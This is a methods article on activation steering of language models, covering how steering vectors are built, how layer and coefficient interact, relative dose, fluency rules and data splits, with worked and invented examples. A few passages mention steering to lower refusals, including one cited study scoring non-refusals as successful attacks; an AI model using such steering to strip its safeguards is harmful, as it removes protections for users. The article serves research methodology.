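# Choosing and reporting activation steering settings with designed experiments

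## Activation steering and the choices it requires

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models less sycophantic, to make them refuse requests more or less often, and to shift the topic or tone of their writing. Steering requires only some contrasting examples and access to the model's internals, with no training run.

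Activation steering requires the user to choose where in the model to add the vector, how strongly to add it, and which examples to compute it from. These choices can affect the results considerably. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered a model into producing undesirable text, such as answers unfaithful to their source, and trained detectors on that text. They compared these detectors with ones trained on undesirable text that the same model produced when prompted. Steering gave the better detector in 41 of the 136 settings they tried, so a researcher who tried only one setting could have concluded either that steering was better than prompting or that it was not.

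### How steering works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, often more than thirty. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received, so each token's vector is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its value at one layer and one token is the activation, written h. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, h has 1,600 components. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities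 for the next token.

Anything an experimenter adds to the running total at a middle layer therefore reaches all the later layers. The addition has a predictable meaning only if a concept such as honesty or toxicity corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in activation space. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, comparing activations on contrasting examples should reveal the direction.

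The usual way to compare them is a difference in means. The experimenter collects N pairs of construction prompts, each with one text that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The model processes both texts, and the experimenter records the activation at a chosen layer and token: hᵢ⁺ for the text with the behaviour in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ for its opposite. The steering vector v is the average difference:

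v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

When the model later responds to new inputs, the experimenter replaces the activation at the chosen layer:

h → h + αv

A positive coefficient α steers the model toward the behaviour, a negative one steers it away, and zero leaves it unsteered. Papers also call α the multiplier, the injection coefficient, the steering factor or the steering scale.

An invented example with only two components shows the arithmetic. Suppose three pairs of construction prompts give these activations:

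| Pair | With the behaviour | With its opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 7) | (4, 4) | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (6, 10) | (5, 4) | (1, 6) |
| 3 | (8, 8) | (5, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Mean | | | (3, 4) |

The three differences vary because each reflects incidental wording as well as the behaviour, and averaging them reduces the effect of the wording. If a new prompt's activation at this layer is (8, 6), steering changes it to (11, 10) with α = 1, (14, 14) with α = 2, and (5, 2) with α = −1.

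The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and the activation (8, 6) has length 10, so α = 1 adds a vector half as long as the activation. At a layer where activations had length 50, the same vector and α would add only a tenth of their length. The coefficient alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the steering is relative to the activations. The relative dose η measures this as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer. The behaviour need not increase in proportion to α, because the layers above the intervention are not linear. Strong steering also tends to damage the text. Deshpande's group found that larger coefficients generally came with more of the target behaviour but less coherent writing.

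The method in this form dates from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to get a less noisy direction. Later papers usually cite this second paper as Rimsky et al. (2024).

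### What a study has to decide

The steering equation has three symbols, but using it requires many decisions. Deshpande and colleagues list fourteen, from the rule for pairing examples to the length of the generated text. By their count, the main experiments vary two of these, the size of the model and the coefficient, and hold the other twelve fixed. Their table, however, has fifteen rows. It marks four as varied because the method of computing the vector and the number of layers steered also changed somewhere in the study. They acknowledge that other values for the fixed items might change the findings, and that they did not measure by how much.

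Two more studies illustrate how much practice differs. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) steered models that answer questions about images, so that they would respond to an ambiguous question ("What is the man holding?", with several men in view) by asking for clarification or listing possible answers. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of concepts in personality, sentiment and language style, ranging from broad intentions to the use of one particular word.

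| Choice | Deshpande and colleagues | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Construction prompts | 128 pairs, matched at random | One pair (Turner and colleagues); hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with two opposite answer letters (Panickssery and colleagues) |
| Token at which activations are read | Last token of the input | The answer letter (Panickssery and colleagues) |
| Layer or layers steered | All layers; one layer in a side experiment | Layer 21, or layers 20 to 24 (Riedler and colleagues); one layer per model (Xu and colleagues) |
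| Coefficient | 0.1 to 1.0 with all layers; 7 to 19 with one | Usually 3 to 20 (Turner and colleagues) |
| Tokens that receive the vector | The last token at every step of generation | Every token after the prompt (Panickssery and colleagues); the start of the prompt (Turner and colleagues) |
| Evaluation prompts | 100 per concept | 50 per behaviour (Panickssery and colleagues); 30 per concept (Xu and colleagues) |
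| Decoding | Temperature 1.0, 256 tokens, one response per prompt | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.3, frequency penalty 1.0 (Turner and colleagues) |
| Scoring | A model's rating from 1 to 5, plus measures of coherence and diversity | Probability of the answer that matches the behaviour (Panickssery and colleagues); a yes-or-no verdict from a model (Riedler and colleagues) |

The list of fourteen items omits scoring and the evaluation prompts, which are the inputs the experimenter uses to test the steered model. Both belong on the list, since changing either can change the reported number even if the intervention stays the same.

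Decoding, which turns the model's probabilities into text, is easy to overlook for a similar reason. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens, and a frequency penalty discourages repetition. When Turner and colleagues compared their steering with rival methods, they took some of the rivals' scores from earlier papers that used a top-p of 1.0 and no frequency penalty. Part of any gap between those scores and their own could come from sampling. They did check whether their qualitative demonstrations depended on the sampling settings. An outside researcher who did not know their settings chose different ones, and the demonstrations still worked.

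Some choices also affect each other. Riedler and colleagues computed some vectors from multiple-choice answers and others from free-form responses. The free-form vectors were longer, so the team halved the range of coefficients it tried with them. Someone who changed the construction prompts but kept the same α would have unintentionally changed the steering strength too.

A setting is one combination of all the choices that a study varies. Thirty layers, ten coefficients and five sets of construction prompts make 1,500 settings, and each setting requires generating and scoring text for every evaluation prompt. Deshpande's group crossed four concepts, four ways of computing the vector, two models and ten coefficients, for a total of 320 combinations, and reduced the evaluation to 100 prompts per combination to keep it feasible.

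### How researchers usually pick a setting

To reduce that work, most researchers settle the choices one at a time. The approach that takes the least work is to choose the layer by convention. Xu and colleagues steered layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, citing earlier work that used a single middle-to-late layer. They then searched for the best coefficient for each concept on a validation set of five questions. With so few questions and scores from 0 to 4, a two-point change in the score of one answer shifts the average by 0.4. They tested the chosen coefficient on 30 other questions, so the final score comes from separate data, but the choice of coefficient may still owe much to chance.

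Riedler and colleagues put more work into choosing the layer. They steered each layer in turn at α = +1 and α = −1, measured the difference in how often the target behaviour appeared, and averaged it over three models and two datasets. Layer 21 worked best for steering a single layer, and layers 20 to 24 for steering five. With the layers fixed, they tuned the coefficient separately for every combination of model, dataset, type of vector, number of layers and generation condition. They selected each of the 72 coefficients from eight magnitudes, subject to a limit on repetitive output. They too kept separate questions for the final test.

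The layer sweep at ±1 comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who ran it on the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used to report the effects. Turner and colleagues describe a "simple grid search" over layers and coefficients and acknowledge that their description "does not have complete statistics".

Picking settings this way would be defensible if good settings carried over from one behaviour to the next, because a rough search would then be enough and nobody would need to repeat it. Turner's group reports that, in their experience, the layer and coefficient are stable and users don't need a new sweep for each purpose. Results from two other groups give some support for this claim about layers. Panickssery's group found that the effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviours they tested, and Riedler's group would have picked the same layers from either of its datasets alone.

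Coefficients look less stable. For the 24 broadest concepts in the three main domains of Xu's benchmark, the coefficients chosen for difference-in-means vectors on Gemma-2-9B range from 3 to 8, though validation on five questions could produce some of that spread. Riedler's group used development sets of 300 examples, and its coefficients for positive steering of one layer with multiple-choice vectors still range from 0.5 to 2.5.

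A more awkward problem is that the layer sweep uses a different strength from most of the later steering. Riedler's group selected layer 21 in a sweep at magnitude 1, but only two of the 18 coefficients they finally chose for multiple-choice vectors at that layer have that magnitude, and the largest in magnitude is −4. Whether layer 21 would also have performed best at the other strengths depends on how layer and coefficient interact, which tuning them in sequence cannot show.

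### Factors, responses and interactions

The design of experiments, a branch of statistics, has a vocabulary for this problem. A factor is a choice that the experiment varies, and its levels are the values tried. For example, layer is a factor, and layers 6 and 25 could be two of its levels. The response is the quantity measured at each setting, such as the gain in the target behaviour over the unsteered model. The main effect of a factor is the change in the response when that factor moves from one level to another, averaged over the levels of the other factors. An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

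The side experiment by Deshpande and colleagues happens to contain a clear case. They steered one layer at a time toward unfaithful answers and trained a detector on the text from each setting. The response is the detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful answer above a randomly chosen faithful one, so that 0.5 amounts to guessing. Four of their 24 settings are enough to show the pattern:

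| | α = 7 | α = 19 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.6878 | 0.5751 | −0.1127 |
| Layer 25 | 0.5854 | 0.6625 | +0.0771 |

The main effect of the coefficient is the average of the two changes, −0.0178. The main effect of moving from layer 6 to layer 25, calculated the same way down the columns, is −0.0075. Both choices matter even though these averages are small, because raising the coefficient hurts at layer 6 and helps at layer 25. The two changes differ by almost 0.19, and this difference is the interaction. The detector trained on prompted text scored 0.6199, so steering at layer 6 beats prompting only at the lower coefficient, and steering at layer 25 beats it only at the higher one.

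Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance plays some part, but the rest of the experiment shows the same pattern. The best coefficient was 9 at layer 6, 15 at layer 17, 19 at layer 25 and 17 at layer 26. Some of this variation may be due to scale, because the vectors had length one at every layer while the activations may have differed in length. Whatever the cause, a sweep of these four layers at α = 7 would have picked layer 6, and one at α = 19 would have picked layer 25.

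Anyone who runs or reads a steering study therefore has three questions to answer. Which setting should the study use, when the best level of one factor can depend on the level of another? How certain is the effect at that setting, when the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate it, a problem known as selection bias? And what must the study report so that others can compare its result with theirs?

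## Deciding what to measure and how to scale the settings

### Different questions need different summaries

A team can use the same grid of steering results to answer several questions, and the answers can be very different. In an invented example, a team wants a chat model to admit more often that it is unsure. The model has 33 layers, numbered 0 to 32. The team steers one layer at a time at four relative doses, and a second model judges the answers to 200 questions. The table gives the percentage-point gain over the unsteered model in the share of answers that admit uncertainty. A dash marks a setting where the text was too broken to use.

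| Layer | η = 0.05 | η = 0.10 | η = 0.20 | η = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 | – |
| 16 | 2 | 7 | 14 | – |
| 24 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

To show that steering can change this behaviour at all, the team needs only one setting with a real effect. It should take the setting with the largest gain and retest it on fresh questions. If every setting had failed, the conclusion would apply only to the layers and doses in the table.

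If the team wants the best setting, it is layer 16 at a dose of 0.20, though its 14 points are probably an overestimate because it is the best of twelve noisy scores. If the team wants to know how a typical setting does, the median over all twelve is 3 points, counting the dashes as zero. To measure how wide the usable range is, the team first has to decide what counts as useful. With a minimum of 5 points, four of the twelve settings qualify: doses of 0.10 and 0.20 at layer 16, and a dose of 0.20 at layers 8 and 24.

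The question also affects which settings to run. A search for the best setting can concentrate on promising regions. A median is informative only if the grid represents settings that people would plausibly use, because adding more doses below 0.05 would lower the median even if the model stayed the same. Measuring a usable range requires closely spaced doses near its edges.

Published studies summarize their grids in different ways. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how far behaviour moves between a negative and a positive coefficient while almost all the output stays readable. Neither number can be converted into the other. Reinforcement learning, where results also depend heavily on settings, has the same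 problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends planning the choice of settings around the experiment's goal, and generally advises against reporting only the best setting's performance.

### Which choices to study, tune or hold fixed

Once the question is clear, each choice in the experiment gets a role. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide to tuning machine-learning models, distinguishes three roles. Scientific choices are the ones whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. Nuisance choices need tuning so that the comparison is fair. Fixed choices keep one value throughout, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

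Suppose a team wants to know whether multiple-choice or free-form construction prompts give the better steering vector. Prompt type is the scientific choice. The coefficient is a nuisance choice, and the team should tune it separately for each prompt type because the two vectors may differ in length. The team can keep the sampling temperature fixed, in which case the result applies to that temperature. If the team instead asks which layer works best, layer becomes the scientific choice and prompt type can stay fixed.

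Google recommends fixing a nuisance choice when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than tuning would be. Fixing it does more harm when it interacts more strongly with the scientific choice. In the detector experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, layer 6 did best at one coefficient and layer 25 at another, so the coefficient is a poor choice to fix when comparing layers.

Google's definition assumes the experimenter wants the best value of each nuisance choice. Averaging over these choices makes more sense for a question about typical performance, since a typical user won't have tuned them.

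Some settings exist only for some methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares four methods that add a vector and varies their strength on a shared scale. Its other baselines rotate the activation or move it part of the way toward a new value, so their strength is an angle or a fraction. Giving every method the same numerical strength would be meaningless, so a fair comparison requires tuning each method on its own scale, with similar effort.

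### Choosing a response

The cheapest response comes from multiple-choice questions. The model sees two lettered answers, one that matches the target behaviour and one that doesn't, and the experimenter reads the model's logits for the two letters. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. With z⁺ for the matching answer and z⁻ for the other, the logit difference is m = z⁺ − z⁻, the response in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025). Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses the probability of the matching answer, counting only the two options:

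p = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

For a single question, the two measures contain the same information, but their averages over many questions can rank settings differently. Raising m from 0 to 1 raises p from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising m from 3 to 4 raises p only from 0.95 to 0.98. The probability therefore gives most weight to questions on which the model was undecided. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the correct letter has the higher logit, changes only when m crosses zero. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) includes a test of this kind to check its results without a language model as judge.

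Multiple choice has two weaknesses as a measurement. The first is that p ignores all output other than the two answer letters. If steering has damaged the model so badly that it gives the matching letter a probability of 2% and the other letter 1%, p is still 0.67, which looks normal.

The other problem is that steering may favour a letter instead of a meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from questions in which A, B and C always stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. Under all five new assignments, steering shifted log-likelihood more for the original letters (3.00 to 4.13) than for the intended meanings (−0.97 to 2.18). One of their four models and one of their other datasets showed the opposite pattern. Varying which letter stands for which meaning in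 the evaluation prompts will reveal the problem if it occurs.

Free text is closer to how people use models, and multiple-choice gains don't always carry over to it. But free text has to be scored, and the scorer's errors may depend on the setting. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and compared the results with an independent judge's on 160 responses. The search was almost always right when it reported a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. It agreed with the judge on 78.1% of responses overall, but on only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at a coefficient of 20, where much of the text had collapsed into repetition. An error that grows with the coefficient will look like an effect of the coefficient, so a check on the scorer should include responses from the strongest settings.

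General capability needs to be measured on different data from the target behaviour. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) separates control datasets, which test the target behaviour, from capability datasets, which are unrelated to it. Results on capability datasets cover only the capabilities tested. For example, Raj chose coefficients that limited the loss on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. When the permitted loss was 3 percentage points, the chosen settings still reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by an average of 10.24 points. That test used 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

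### When broken text looks like success

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) give the clearest account of how strong steering damages text. They steered 13 models with vectors for topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity while the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used coefficients from −5 to 5, usually with 250 articles per setting.

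Across all the models, coefficients beyond 2 in either direction substantially reduced quality. For toxicity, the decline was steep beyond 1. As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, more often for sentiment than for readability, and then repeated words associated with the target. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Prompting for the same property reduced the strength required. In Gemma 12B, a coefficient of 0.5 with such a prompt shifted sentiment about as far as 1.5 without one.

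The first stage is harder to detect because an invented fact can be stated fluently. Braun and colleagues also compared the summaries with reference summaries, and a fluency check alone would not replace that comparison.

The second stage can inflate the measured effect. In the same study, toxicity rose only at coefficients of about 2 or more, where the text often turned into loops of toxic words. A classifier can rate such a loop as toxic, so some of the apparent control may be broken output. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes the same risk in its own measure, which counts any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, so a single word repeated to the length limit would count. That paper therefore excludes responses in which one token makes up more than 40% of the text, or in which the number of distinct tokens is less than 30% of the total. When the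 aim is to increase refusals, broken text lowers the measured effect instead, because a search for refusal phrases finds none and records a failure.

Broken text can also make a layer look steerable when it isn't. Suppose a model chooses option A half the time, and a positive coefficient leaves this unchanged while a negative one makes every answer unreadable. The share of A answers is then 50% on one side and 0% on the other, so the layer appears to have a steering range of 50 points. Liu and colleagues found such inflated ranges in early layers. They keep unreadable answers in the denominator, and they accept an interval of coefficients only if the mean and maximum shares of unreadable answers both stay below 1%.

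Deleting the broken responses creates a different bias. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are broken and 30 of the other 40 show the target behaviour. The success rate is 75% if the experimenter deletes the broken responses and 30% if they count as failures. If the unsteered rate is 35%, steering appears to raise it by 40 points under the first method and lower it by 5 under the second. Khan and colleagues deleted flagged responses, about 24% of the total at one layer. Counting broken responses as failures is safer when the aim is to increase a behaviour, and they shouldn't count as successes when the aim is to reduce one.

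### Setting the fluency rule in advance

A fluency rule says which settings are eligible, and existing rules differ widely:

- Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, require at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence score under a well-behaved system prompt, and then choose the setting with the most of the target trait.
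- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the highest strength at which the incoherence score is at most 10%.
- *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) requires a mean coherence rating above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The mean score can be acceptable even when many responses are broken. If half the responses score 5 and the other half score 1, the mean is 3 and the setting passes the last of these rules. It would fail a rule that limits the share of broken responses.

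The measure of fluency matters as well as the cut-off. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) flags very short responses, a word repeated six times in a row, and long runs of one character. These checks missed a setting that produced placeholder text. Under the unsteered model, that text had an average negative log-probability of 1.41 per token, against 0.32 for text generated without steering. Loops may escape this measure because they soon become predictable, so it is sensible to use both kinds of check. If a language model also rates coherence, its instructions should separate coherence from the target behaviour, as the judge's prompt in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does.

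The experimenter should write the rule down before seeing any gains, because several cut-offs may be defensible and the choice between them can change the headline result. In the invented example, suppose that at a dose of 0.20, 8% of the answers are incoherent at layer 16 and 4% at layer 24. With a limit of 10%, the best gain is 14 points. A limit of 5% excludes the layer 16 setting, and the best gain could fall to 8 points. The team in the example sets the limit at 10% and counts every incoherent answer as a failure to admit uncertainty.

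### Putting layers and models on a common scale

The same raw coefficient can be weak at one layer and strong at another, so experimenters should compare settings by relative dose:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the mean length of the unsteered activations at that layer. The sign of α still has to be reported separately.

Layer numbers need a similar correction, since models differ in depth. Raj uses fractional depth, ℓ/(L − 1), for layer ℓ of a model with L layers numbered from 0. Layer 17 is at a depth of 0.63 in a 28-layer model and 0.55 in a 32-layer model. In his study, the best layers were at depths of about 0.35 to 0.52 in three models and 0.63 to 0.70 in a fourth, so no single fractional depth was best for all four.

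In the invented example, suppose the steering vector has length 1 at every layer and the activations grow longer with depth:

| Layer | Fractional depth | Mean activation length | η at α = 4 | η at α = 12 | α needed for η = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 150 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 30 |

At α = 12, steering is mild at layer 24 and destructive at layer 8, where the text already breaks at a dose of 0.40. A sweep over layers at α = 4 would probably select layer 8, which gains 6 points, because the other two layers receive so little steering. At an equal dose of 0.20, however, layer 8 gains the least of the three.

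Published measurements show roughly which doses are large. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at layers 22 to 24 have mean lengths of about 244 to 391, and the difference-in-means vectors have lengths of 33 to 59, so a relative dose of 1 would be roughly seven times as large as the measured difference. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) aims for a relative dose of about 0.15. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* tests relative doses from 0.05 to 0.5, and its strongest settings reduce coherence.

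Ignoring the scale can produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models toward concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw coefficient, the effect grew steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the same coefficient added a vector whose length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation length, depending on the model. The raw units, the measure of success, and the fixed layer and strength had together produced the trend, and correcting any one of these three choices removed it. With all three corrected, the estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate trend remains possible.

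The study by Khan and colleagues has a similar problem across layers. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many simpler directions, and tested whether the arrangement of these directions predicts how large a coefficient each feature needs. In Gemma-2-2B, the prediction worked at layers 20 and 22 but failed at layer 24, where much of the text collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the activation length, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same grid of coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, 46% of features at layer 36 did not reach the target at any coefficient in the grid, compared with 3% at layer 20. The reported limit on steering at later layers may therefore partly reflect the grid, and Khan and colleagues recommend calibrating it for each layer.

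The figure of 2.5 is a ratio of absolute lengths. If the force was the coefficient times the activation length, as their explanation implies, the relative dose was the same at both layers and can't explain the collapse. But their steering equation doesn't multiply the coefficient by the activation length. If they applied the equation as written, with directions of equal length, the relative dose was about 2.5 times smaller at layer 24. Reporting η at each layer would have removed the ambiguity.

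### Which activations to average

The mean activation length depends on which tokens are averaged. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much activation lengths vary by token position at 75% depth. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, averaged over ten collections of text.

| Tokens measured | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Gemma-2-9B-it |
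|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 11.0% | 12.5% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Last in the prompt | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 52.7% |
| All in the prompt | 478.8% | 140.0% | 126.1% | 99.6% |

Much of the variation across prompt tokens in the Llama and Qwen models comes from the first token, whose activation can be far longer than the others. If the first token's activation has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10, the mean is 19.9, and the dose calculated from it is about half of what those 99 tokens receive. The average should cover the tokens that receive the vector, with the first token excluded or reported separately.

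A mean works well when activation lengths are similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that, from the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of last-token lengths was at most 14.6% of the mean in eight models. The Gemma-2-9B result shows that lengths aren't always this similar. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* instead scales the added vector to each token's own activation, so every token gets the same relative dose. This is a different intervention from adding a fixed vector, and a paper should describe it as such.

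### What relative dose leaves unmatched

The same relative dose can change activations in different ways. Adding a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 10 gives a dose of 0.5. If the two point the same way, the activation grows to length 15 and keeps its direction. If they are at right angles, it grows only to about 11.2 and turns by about 27 degrees. The relative dose combines these changes in length and direction into one number, but Aparin and Gaintseva found that direction carries nearly all the information about the concepts they studied, while length affects whether the text stays stable.

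The model's output is also more sensitive to changes at some layers than at others, which Gao and colleagues note as a limitation of their comparison of layers at matched vector lengths. In addition, η does not account for how many tokens or layers receive the vector. Researchers can instead match settings by how much they change the output on unrelated prompts, though this requires additional runs.

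A common scale lets a grid compare layers fairly, but the experimenter still has to search the grid. Wu and colleagues steered the five Qwen3 models at two-thirds depth with a relative dose of 1, and measured the share of concepts that passed their tests for a specific effect. The shares were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, with no clear pattern by model size. When they chose each model's layer and dose using other concepts, the shares rose to between 0.71 and 1.00. Every model did best at a depth of about 0.8.

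### Dividing the data before the first run

Before the first run, the experimenter should divide the examples into three sets, so that results already seen can't influence the split. The experimenter computes the steering vector from prompts in the construction set, and uses the selection set for every comparison between settings, including checks against the fluency rule. The confirmation set is used only once, after the setting is fixed, to measure that setting's effect.

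Raj divided his sycophancy examples into 900 for construction, 300 for selection and 300 for confirmation, and used the same division for all four models. He also split each capability benchmark in two, so that a coefficient chosen because it appeared harmless on some questions would be tested on different ones.

Randomly assigning individual prompts isn't always enough, because variants of one scenario belong in the same set. Gao and colleagues, for example, kept all examples with the same social setting and behaviour together. What to hold out also depends on the claim. Holding out questions is enough to show that a setting works on new questions about one behaviour, but showing that it works for new concepts requires holding out whole concepts, as Wu's group did.

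The sets can differ in size. The team in the invented example has 800 questions and assigns 200 to construction, 200 to selection and 400 to confirmation. Testing twelve settings and the unsteered model on the selection set requires 2,600 responses. Confirmation requires 800, even with twice as many questions, because it tests only the chosen setting and the unsteered model.

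## Choosing the prompts and measuring how much they matter

The construction prompts, which produce the vector, and the evaluation prompts, which test it, are both samples from a wider population of possible prompts. In the invented example, another team studying how readily a model admits uncertainty would have written 800 different questions, computed a slightly different vector and measured a slightly different gain.

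Statisticians call a factor fixed when the conclusions concern only the levels tested, and random when those levels represent a wider population. Layer is usually fixed. Questions are almost always random, because the conclusions are meant to apply beyond the particular questions tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats both questions and prompt wordings as random, and temperature and the choice of model as fixed. The wordings have to be interchangeable, so they can differ in phrasing, but the task, answer format and scoring must stay the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may change what the test measures, so it should be a separate factor.

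The error bar should include the variation among the levels of a random factor, such as prompt wording. A researcher can leave this variation out by limiting the claim to one exact wording.

### How many construction prompts are enough

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions, with each dataset covering one behaviour. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When each vector was built from only 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same prompt type varied enough to hide any differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws of examples gave nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

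Some of that agreement may come from overlap between the draws. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, and 500 remain after the test set is removed. Two random draws of 200 from those 500 would share about 80 examples, and two draws of 500 would be identical.

In a follow-up master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted in 2026), Braun measured how quickly the steering vector stabilises as pairs are added. Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each dataset, then drew 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity between the subset vectors and the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Vectors for behaviours that were easier to steer stabilised with fewer pairs.

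These subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which again raises the agreement. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose each pair's difference is a shared direction plus incidental variation, and the incidental parts are roughly at right angles to the shared direction and to each other. Let k be the average squared length of the incidental part divided by the squared length of the shared part. Two vectors built from separate sets of n pairs then have a cosine of about

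1 / (1 + k/n)

Under this model, if the vector from 150 pairs has a cosine of 0.95 with the vector from the 500 pairs that include them, k is about 24. Two vectors from separate sets of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of only about 0.86.

The size of the construction set also affects the steering strength. Incidental variation that hasn't averaged out lengthens the vector by a factor of √(1 + k/n). With k = 24, a vector from 10 pairs is about 1.8 times as long as the shared direction, and one from 150 pairs is about 1.08 times as long. The same coefficient therefore gives the 10-pair vector a relative dose 1.7 times that of the 150-pair vector, and the excess points in irrelevant directions.

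In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) varied the number of construction examples and the coefficient together in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from small sets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger sets kept improving as the coefficient rose. They illustrate this with a single persona, a vegan. They also report that the measured activation differences shrank as the sets grew, so the vectors from larger sets may have worked better at higher coefficients partly because they were shorter. Comparing the sets at equal relative dose would show how much of the benefit comes from a better direction.

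The number of examples needed also depends on the type of prompt. When Braun put an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question and read the activation before the answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 on most datasets. However, if every pair uses the same two instructions, the effect of their incidental wording is in every activation difference and adding questions won't average it out, so a stable vector can still depend heavily on one instruction.

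### Which text to use and where to read the activations

Braun and colleagues also compared seven types of construction prompt. Each type includes a prefilled answer, an instruction, five worked examples, or some combination of these. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 questions, at layer 13 and usually with a coefficient of 1. Every type increased the target behaviour on average, but none was the most effective on every dataset.

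The vectors for the same behaviour were often very different across prompt types, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun's thesis adds that largely the same datasets were easy to steer with different prompt types, with many correlations above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and negative for some pairs of prompt types. The prompt type therefore made little difference to the average effect but a larger difference to which answers changed.

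Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found much larger differences. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters toward 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry and refusing to answer. They varied the text the model read and the readout, meaning the tokens whose activations went into the vector. Each vector came from 16 prompts. A response counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. The table gives the average success rate:

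| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The last token is the better readout by 0.143 when the text is a prompt alone, but the mean is better by 0.178 when the text includes both prompt and answer. Averaged over the three kinds of text, the two readouts differ by less than 0.01.

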